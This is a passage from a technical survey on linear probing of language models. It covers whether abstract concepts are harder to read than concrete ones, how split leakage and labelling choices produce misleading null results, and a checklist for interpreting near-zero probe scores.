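Memorization may partly explain another of Ghosh and Jiang's results. They trained a small network to predict a noun's rating from the activation, and its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 to 0.92 when the prompt included the sentence and at 0.98 when the prompt contained only the noun. A correlation of 0.98 requires the ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.96. If the same noun occurs in both training and test examples, the network can memorize its rating, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorized random tags.

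### Agreement between models and people

Ghosh and Jiang also cite evidence that concreteness drives much of the agreement between people and language models about which words are similar. This evidence doesn't show that models represent concrete words better. Suppose people and a model both separate concrete words from abstract ones, and this division accounts for half the variance in each set of similarity scores. The two sets will then correlate at 0.5 even if people and the model agree on nothing within either group.

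*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses SCRIBE, a set of interpretable semantic properties, to predict the brain activity of seven people, and measures how much of the predicted activity Llama 2 7B can also predict. This shared part was larger for the ten most concrete properties than for the ten most abstract, both across the whole brain and in three of four language regions.

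If Llama lacked abstract information that the brain uses, the abstract properties should have predicted more of the brain activity that Llama could not predict. They did not do so significantly in any region. With seven participants, the study could have missed a real difference, but the results fit the simpler explanation that the abstract properties predicted less brain activity overall.

In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared text-only Llama models with versions also trained on images. They rounded each word's concreteness rating to a whole number, used t-SNE to map the activations in two dimensions, and measured how widely words with the same rounded rating were spread. Points scattered in random directions would give a value of 1 on this measure.

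| Rounded rating | 8B, text only | 11B, with images | 70B, text only | 90B, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (abstract) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 (concrete) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The most concrete words form the tightest group and the most abstract words the second tightest, so the spread does not grow steadily with abstraction. Rounding explains part of this pattern. A rounded rating of 1 or 5 covers only half a point on the scale, while the others cover a full point. Words from a narrower range should be more alike. Roy and colleagues report that training on images had its largest effect on the most concrete words, but their figures show slightly larger drops for the most abstract words (0.12 and 0.11 for the two model sizes) than for the most concrete (0.10 for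 both). A tight group isn't necessarily an advantage for probing, because a probe for "dog" has to separate dogs from other concrete things.

### Guesses about injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts chosen to vary in concreteness and frequency. They added a concept's direction to a language model's activations, told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

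"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses, and "dog", the next most common, made up 6%. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses had an average concreteness of 4.06, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete than the injected concepts, and they were more common words.

Lederman and Mahowald analyse the concreteness of the wrong guesses, not whether models detect or identify concrete concepts more often than abstract ones. Comparing those rates would also require correcting for default answers. A model that often says "dog" will sometimes identify an injected "dog" by luck, but it will hardly ever identify "justice" that way. The grading could add to this advantage for concrete concepts, because the grader accepted related concepts and could therefore count "apple" as correct for other foods. Subtracting how often the model gives the same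 answer when researchers inject a different concept would remove much of this bias.

### Relations that stay the same across formats

Another sense of "abstract" is independence from wording and context. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) tested this kind of abstraction using relations between words. They gave Llama 3.1 models a few examples of a relation, such as "big" and "small" for antonyms, then a new word whose counterpart the models had to supply. They presented each relation in several formats. For antonyms, these were open questions in English, open questions in French and multiple-choice questions. For "previous" and "next", in one format the models had to name the neighbour of an item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. In the others, they had to name the item before or after an asterisk in a row of letters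 or words.

For every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), they measured how similar its outputs were for each pair of prompts. They correlated these similarities with whether the two prompts shared a relation (1 if so, 0 if not). The best head's correlation was 0.75 for the verbal relations, which included antonyms, categories and translation, but no head exceeded 0.16 for "previous" and "next".

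The score is a rank correlation with a yes-or-no variable, so it can't reach 1. If a share *p* of the pairs have the same relation, the maximum score is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.82 for three equally common relations and 0.87 for two. The scores for the verbal relations were therefore close to the maximum, and the difference in maximum can't explain the low score for "previous" and "next".

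Opiełka and colleagues call "previous" and "next" more abstract than "antonym", but none of the three is tangible, so the result isn't evidence about concreteness. The formats also differ more for "previous" and "next" than for "antonym". Naming the day after Monday requires recalling a memorized list, while finding the letter after an asterisk requires only the prompt. Finding an antonym takes much the same operation in English and French.

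The method also measures how much a relation dominates the activations, not whether a probe could detect it. If format accounts for most of the variation, prompts will cluster by format even when a smaller, consistent difference separates "previous" from "next". Training a probe on days of the week and testing it on rows of letters would show whether such a difference exists. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly and 62% of those about rows, so it clearly had some way of distinguishing the two relations. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their linear methods could miss a nonlinear distinction.

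They do have some evidence that the model relies on familiar sequences. In puzzles that require the next letter of an alphabet, its accuracy was 35% with the normal order, 10% with two letters moved and 0% with ten moved. This supports their claim that the model lacks a general concept of "next", though even 35% is a poor score and the puzzles may be hard for other reasons.

A later paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), confirms that some components group prompts by relation across languages and question types. These are mostly not the components that most strongly affect the model's answers. A researcher who probed only the influential components could therefore conclude that the model's representation of a relation depends on format, even though other components represent it independently of format.

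### Parent and child terms in hierarchies

The remaining sense is generality. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. They derived a direction for each parent term, then counted how often a child's activation had its largest dot product with the direction of the correct parent. These are the accuracies, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy:

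| Domain | Levels | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| People | 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Organisms | 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Locations | 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Research topics | 3 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Research topics are intangible and have the lowest accuracy in every model, but organizations, which are hardly tangible either, have the highest. Locations and research topics also have an extra level with 79 to 169 possible parents, depending on the domain and model, while no level in the other domains has more than 48. This extra level makes the task harder and lowers the average accuracy for those two domains.

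Comparing research topics with locations avoids that problem, and topics still score 0.09 to 0.23 lower. However, the correct parent of a topic is partly a matter of convention, unlike the continent of a city such as Cairo. In one example, the classification puts information retrieval under computer science, and computer science under physical sciences, but the probe predicted social sciences at the last step.

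Lucky guesses may add to the gap. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that each model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. At the deepest level, Llama 3.1 8B identified 90% of the locations but 44% of the research topics. If it chose at random among five options whenever it hadn't learned the answer, about a third of the topics kept would be lucky guesses, compared with 3% of the locations. The probe would then be applied to many relations that the model had never learned.

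To compare general with specific terms, Sakata and colleagues corrected the scores at each level for chance, since there are only five continents to choose from but up to 169 countries. Their examples include errors at both levels, so the more general category is not always easier. Llama 3.1 8B placed the Chinese city of Leping in the wrong country, India, but in the right region, Eastern Asia. It correctly classed dolphins as cetaceans but put cetaceans under fish.

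### Word frequency

A model may represent a concept better simply because its training data contain more examples. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this for 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the activation of the subject ("Miles Davis") to the activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often this made the model switch to another object, such as "guitar".

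The success rate correlated (0.82) with the logarithm of how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. It averaged more than 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together a mean of about 1,100 times for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations with frequent enough pairs usually reached high success rates even early in training. Frequency may not be the only cause, since facts that people mention often may also be simpler.

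Merullo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a linear map worked for more than 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations. They did not test concreteness, but cities and stars are both physical objects, so linear representations can vary this much without a difference in concreteness.

Frequency could favour either concrete or abstract concepts, since some concrete words are rare, such as "maggot", and some abstract words are common, such as "idea". Matching the words on frequency isn't enough, because a model can also learn about a concept from texts that don't name it. Suppose, as before, that 95% of texts about dogs contain the word "dog" and 20% of texts about justice contain the word "justice". If both words appear in the same number of relevant texts, the training data contain nearly five times as many texts about justice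 as about dogs.

Ghosh and Jiang's sentence pairs control for word frequency most directly, since they keep the noun the same. Sakata and colleagues' filter partly controls for it by removing many facts too rare for the model to have learned. Frequency is a weak explanation for Opiełka and colleagues' result, since days of the week and letters of the alphabet must be among the most common sequences in any training data.

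### Ambiguity and dependence on context

Ambiguous words cause labelling errors. If a researcher collects texts by searching for "justice", some will be about a government department or a judge with the title Justice. Suppose 30% of the positive texts use the word in one of these senses and get the same scores as negative texts. Even a probe that detects justice perfectly would then have an AUROC of only 0.85. "Dog" has other senses too, as in "hot dog", so the effect depends on the particular words, not only on how abstract they are.

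Ambiguity also affects studies of how people understand concepts. Durstewitz and Buehler point out that people who see a word without context may respond to different senses of it. More varied answers for abstract words may therefore mean that people were thinking of different concepts, rather than understanding the same concept differently. Ghosh and Jiang controlled for ordinary ambiguity by removing nouns with an unrelated abstract sense, such as the "root" of a number.

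Context can change an activation even when a word has only one sense. In Ghosh and Jiang's experiments, predictions of a noun's concreteness matched its published rating better in early layers than in later ones, where activations depend more on the sentence. A rating of the isolated word therefore describes the concept less well in later layers.

An exploratory experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, suggests that abstract terms depend more on context than concrete ones. The experiment placed ten abstract terms, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone", in five sentence frames, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of features. In at least four of the five frames, 57 features responded mainly to the concrete terms and 18 mainly to the abstract ones. About 30% of these features seemed to reflect coincidences in the word list,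 such as the letter "m", but removing them would leave the ratio of concrete to abstract features at about three to one.

The ratio may still come from the choice of terms. "Limestone", "granite" and "volcano" may share features because they all belong to geology, while "censorship" and "immigration policy" have less in common. With only ten terms on each side, replacing a few could change the result. The experiment also counted features and did not measure how well a probe could detect each concept.

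Roy and colleagues propose to measure dependence on context by how widely each token's attention spreads over the other tokens. They predict that attention will spread more widely for abstract words. However, they assigned a concreteness score of 0 to unrated function words, such as articles and prepositions, and 5 to unrated proper names. A correlation between concreteness and attention could therefore come from the difference between function words and names. The comparison should also match tokens on position, because later tokens have more text to attend to.

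Researchers should control for context-dependence only if they want to know whether abstraction affects probe scores in some other way. If abstract concepts vary more between situations because of what they are, this variation may be why abstraction lowers a score. Holding it constant would then remove part of the effect, so researchers who want to know whether abstraction has any effect should let contexts vary naturally. Frequency and labelling errors, by contrast, are confounds, since justice would be no less abstract if people wrote about it more often or labelled it more carefully.

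None of these studies shows that abstraction itself lowers probe scores. The strongest evidence for such an effect is the lower accuracy for research topics than for locations, which appears in all four models and involves hierarchies with the same number of levels. But this comparison covers only one tangible domain and one intangible domain, and the intangible one has uncertain classifications and probably many lucky guesses. The high accuracy for organizations also makes it less likely that intangible concepts score lower in general. Abstraction could still have an effect, since no study here trained separate probes for many concrete and abstract concepts while controlling for frequency and ambiguity.

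## Null results and interventions: what a near-zero score licenses

A model may still represent an abstract concept when a probe finds no signal for it. Several published failures had other causes, such as a faulty split of the examples, a bug in how text reached the model, a probe that could not have detected the concept, or labels that did not match how the network stores the information.

### A near-copy with the opposite label

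In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) studied language models that break a passage into separate factual claims, a common first step in automatic fact-checking. The passages were biographies in which Yen had altered a year, and the model sometimes silently restored the original year. To detect conflicts between text and memory, Yen trained linear probes on 852 activations of Qwen2.5-7B from an existing dataset of minimal pairs. In one passage of each pair, a false answer replaces the true one, which reverses the label.

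Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, when Yen assigned each example to the training or test set at random. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept the members of each pair in the same set.

The difference of class means shows how a split can do this. Write each activation as *t* + *yc*, where *t* is the part that both members of a pair share (topic and wording), *c* is the concept's direction and *y* is 1 or −1.

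1. The split puts the negative member, *t* − *c*, in the training set and the positive member, *t* + *c*, in the test set.
2. Training adds up the positive examples and subtracts the negative ones, so −*t* becomes part of the probe's direction. If both members were in the training set, *t* would cancel.
3. The other training examples concern unrelated topics. If those topics are at right angles to *t* and *c*, each example adds only |*c*|² to the test score.
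4. With *n* training examples, the positive test example gets a score proportional to *n*|*c*|² − |*t*|².

The score has the wrong sign whenever the shared part is more than √*n* times as long as the concept part, or about 26 times as long with 680 training examples. This happens because the probe has in effect learned that texts about this topic are negative, and the test text is about that topic. A logistic regression weights the examples differently, but its score can also have the wrong sign when the concept's signal is weak.

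If Yen held out a fifth of the examples, about four in five test examples had their partner in the training set. Assuming the probe's accuracy was 0.56 on the other test examples, it classified only about one in six of those with a partner in training correctly. Having the partner in training lowers accuracy most where the concept is hardest to read, so it can push a weak result below chance while barely changing a strong one. It may also explain the below-chance scores in *PoolBench*.

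### Balanced designs that produce 0% accuracy

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity have met the same problem without near-copies. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe an experiment with two conditions, A and B, and four runs in a brain scanner. Each run measures both conditions once. To keep the order from affecting the results, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two.

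Suppose the conditions have no effect, but the first measurement in every run is 10 and the second is 20. Both conditions average 15 over the four runs, so a standard *t*-test correctly finds no difference. But a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth has an accuracy of 0%, whichever run is held out. If the held-out run has A first, the training runs include one with A first and two with B first. A therefore averages 16.7 in training and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens in reverse when the held-out run has B first.

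This happens because the order is balanced over the whole dataset but not within each run, so anything overrepresented in the test run is underrepresented in the training runs. Görgen and colleagues take an even simpler example from earlier work, in which a classifier ignores the data and predicts the most common training label. If each class has the same number of examples and one example is held out at a time, the class it doesn't belong to is always the majority in the training set, so the accuracy is again 0%.

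Holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random for each run hardly helps someone who runs only one experiment, because single experiments then score 0%, 75% or 100% and only their average is 50%.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the full analysis on stand-ins for the real data. In their example, accuracy is 100%, as it should be, when the condition itself replaces the brain measurements, and 50% when the run number does. It is 0% when the position in the run replaces them, which exposes the fault before anyone has collected data. A researcher who balanced "justice" texts over several newspapers could do the same by feeding the probe the newspaper's name or the length of each text.

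### A duplicated token and a borrowed direction

Yen also applied the probe to Mistral-7B and got an apparent null result, an AUROC of 0.534 with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.59. But the input had two start-of-text markers, because the software that formats conversations for the model inserted one and a later step added another. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the AUROC, so the original null result was uninterpretable. Yen does not interpret the corrected result either, because there was no comparison with random directions for Mistral, so the correction doesn't show that the signal exists.

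Yen trained the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for the existing pairs, then applied it unchanged to the biography claims. One test compared 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year with 62 in which it had copied the altered one. At layer 22, this probe had an AUROC of 0.53, while probes that Yen trained on the claims themselves scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer. The two groups were therefore almost perfectly separable at layer 22, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

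This test also shows that the usual chance range can be too narrow. If a probe's scores were independent of the labels, 95% of AUROCs for groups of 108 and 62 examples would fall between 0.41 and 0.59. Yen drew 1,000 random directions, and their AUROCs at the last layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims probably differ in many ways, and almost any direction picks up some of those differences. For a direction borrowed from another dataset, an AUROC of 0.2 or 0.8 may be no more informative than one of 0.5.

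### A preregistered null result

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports an unusually well-documented probe failure. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B small symbolic mazes with two opening moves, A and B, which led along separate branches to different rewards. The model had to answer with the letter of the better move. The probe read the activation just before the answer and had to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model was about to reject.

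Sion tested the probe on pairs of mazes that differed in the rejected branch, and counted a pair as a success only if the probe was right on both mazes. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and opened the test data once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with the 2.8% (1 in 36) expected from independent guesses and 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's chosen letter. The probe beat one of the four baselines that the plan required it to beat.

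Sion could rule out several explanations. In a separate check, the model solved all 60 shallower mazes and 48 of 60 deeper ones, and the analysis included only mazes it answered correctly. The number of pairs was well above the preregistered minimum of 180. Repeated runs reproduced the activations exactly. The remaining explanations were that the information was not accessible or that the probe could not read it.

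The first follow-up suggested that the probe was at fault. The probe compared the activation with a fixed vector for each candidate label, and it could not identify even the states that the prompt named directly. Simple linear probes could read which letter the model would choose with accuracies of 0.97 or more. Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with the activations the model computed when it read each label, and paired accuracy rose to 0.69. This result was as hard to interpret as the earlier failure, because each maze had only two states at that depth, and a control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one reached 0.82.

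For the next experiment, Sion built pairs of mazes in which the continuation of the rejected branch switched between two candidates whose own activations stayed identical. A probe that used only those activations and the chosen letter would give the same answer in both mazes, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.5. As a positive control, Sion required the probe to pick the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. The probe first reached only 0.399 on this control, and Sion called the result for the rejected branch inconclusive. With more training mazes and a layer selected for the control, it reached 0.886. It also identified the continuation of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756, and scored 0.521 for the rejected branch, with an interval of 0.480 to 0.557.

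This null result is much more informative than the original one. It makes it unlikely that this probe could read the rejected branch nearly as well as the chosen one under these conditions. A small signal remains possible, since Sion estimates that a new test with 600 groups of mazes would have power of only about 0.35 if the true accuracy were 0.52. The chosen-branch control was also somewhat easier, because it included mazes in which the candidates' own activations could help. In mazes where they could not help, the probe still scored 0.712 on the chosen branch, but that result comes from only 26 groups, which Sion selected after seeing the data.

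Accuracy on the rejected branch also depended heavily on the order of the prompt, rising to 0.703 when the rules that differed came before the candidate labels. The activations in that version carried some information about the rejected branch, although Sion could not tell whether the model had computed that branch in advance.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from random games. The training data contained no board positions, yet 99.99% of the model's predicted moves were legal. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

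Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, compared with at least 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but about 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The best linear probe accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

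Suppose that for each square, the network has a direction along which the projection is 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then has a projection of 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, which averages to 0. A white disc has the opposite values and the same average. The class means for "black" and "white" are equal, so the separation is zero, even though the projection and the player's turn together determine the colour exactly. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, confirmed this by training a probe only on Black's turns. The probe worked almost perfectly on those turns, and fairly well on White's turns with its output reversed.

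The 75.0% was misleading. About half the squares are empty on average, and a linear probe can tell which ones. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time. The linear probe was therefore close to chance on colour alone, even though the network's activations determine the board almost completely.

The network also uses these directions. When Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the relabelled probe also works on a single-layer model, so the linear form does not require a deep network.

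An abstract concept could easily have the same problem. Suppose a model has a direction for whether people get more or less than they deserve. Stories with unjust outcomes would lie at both ends, and stories with just outcomes would lie in the middle. A linear probe for "unjust" could then score close to 0.5, while a probe for "more than deserved" scored close to 1.

### Features that need more than one direction

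Relabelling would not be enough if a concept needs several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. In GPT-2, the circle usually lay in the second and third principal components of the relevant features. The first component measured intensity, so a reading vector built from it would not show which day or month a text mentions.

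The months show how badly a single direction can do. Take winter and summer months as positive examples and spring and autumn months as negative ones. Each month has its opposite, six months later, in the same class. On a perfect circle, the projections of each class are then symmetric around the centre for every direction, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Two directions together locate each month and settle its class. (A real probe might still succeed by using information outside the circle.)

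Engels and colleagues recovered the position on the circle with a linear probe that has two outputs, one for each coordinate. They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as guessing would.

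### Scores and use

GPT-2's circle suggests that a concept can be readable without helping the model answer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced part of each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's preference for its most likely next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both.

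| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-specific features cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token. The score stayed almost the same when the token-specific features were removed, but the next token always changed. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the probe-specific features accounted for 29% of the score and removing them changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Most of the truthfulness score depended on features that both traces shared.

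The two probes were almost equally accurate at these layers, with 90.0% for toxicity and 88.2% for truthfulness. The accuracies alone could not show that truthfulness overlaps more with the computation of the next token.

However, the design makes a separation likely. Features that strongly influence the next token tend to appear in its trace, which excludes them from the probe-specific group. Palit and colleagues also removed more token-specific features than probe-specific ones (about 347 versus 190 for toxicity). Finally, behaviour here means only the most likely next token. In a report that quotes an insult, that token may be "removed" whether or not the model represents the insult, but a difference in tone might appear a sentence later.

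The toxicity result also held in Llama-3.2-1B. For truthfulness, removing the probe-specific features from that model had no visible effect on the score, but the probe was only 55.2% accurate, so there was little to remove.

The token-specific features matter most for null results because they determined what the model wrote, yet removing them hardly affected the probes. A probe can therefore miss computation that affects the output, so a near-zero score for "justice" would not show that the concept does not influence what the model writes.

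### An ordered check for a near-zero score

Suppose a "justice" probe has an AUROC of 0.52. The researcher can run the following checks in order, and can make a stronger claim after each one that leaves the score near 0.5.

1. **Split.** Keep each passage on the same side of the split as its rewritten copies and other passages from the same article. If a below-chance score now rises to chance, the old split was the cause. The researcher can claim that the probe does not predict the labels of new texts.
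2. **Pipeline.** Look at the exact tokens the model received, including any start marker, and confirm which token and layer the probe reads. Then run the same code on stand-ins. The label itself should score 1, and text length, source and random numbers should score about 0.5. The claim becomes that this probe finds no signal in these activations.
3. **Power.** With 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, the 95% interval around 0.52 runs from about 0.44 to 0.60. The researcher can claim that this probe's true AUROC on such texts is probably no higher than 0.60. What that implies about the separation depends on the signal purity.
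4. **Positive control of matched difficulty.** Train the same kind of probe on a concept that the model is known to represent, using as many texts, equally reliable labels and a text-only baseline with a similar score. "Dog" is a poor control if most of the dog texts contain the word. If the control succeeds, the researcher can claim that "justice" is harder to read than the control concept by this method.
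5. **Alternative labellings.** Separate "more than deserved" from "less than deserved", label each story from the point of view of one party, or train on one kind of story at a time. Trying many labellings produces lucky successes, so the best one needs fresh test texts. If all of them fail, the claim is that the concept is not linearly readable under any labelling tried.
6. **Non-linear probes.** Try a probe with several outputs and one with a hidden layer, and run both on a network with random weights to see how much they can work out for themselves. They may also need more training texts. If they fail as well, the researcher can claim that none of these probes recovers the concept from this layer and token.
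7. **Behaviour.** Ask the model to judge the same texts. If it does so correctly and a text-only baseline cannot, the information must be somewhere in the network, and the null result applies only to the places and probes tested. If the model fails too, the strongest claim is that neither its activations nor its answers gave any sign of the concept.

Even that claim doesn't show that the concept is absent, because a model may represent something it fails to use, as GPT-2 does with the months. But Sion also insists that a null result from a sensitive, well-powered test must be able to count against a hypothesis. A researcher who still gets a null result after completing all seven checks has good reason to doubt that the model represents justice in a form it can use on texts like these.
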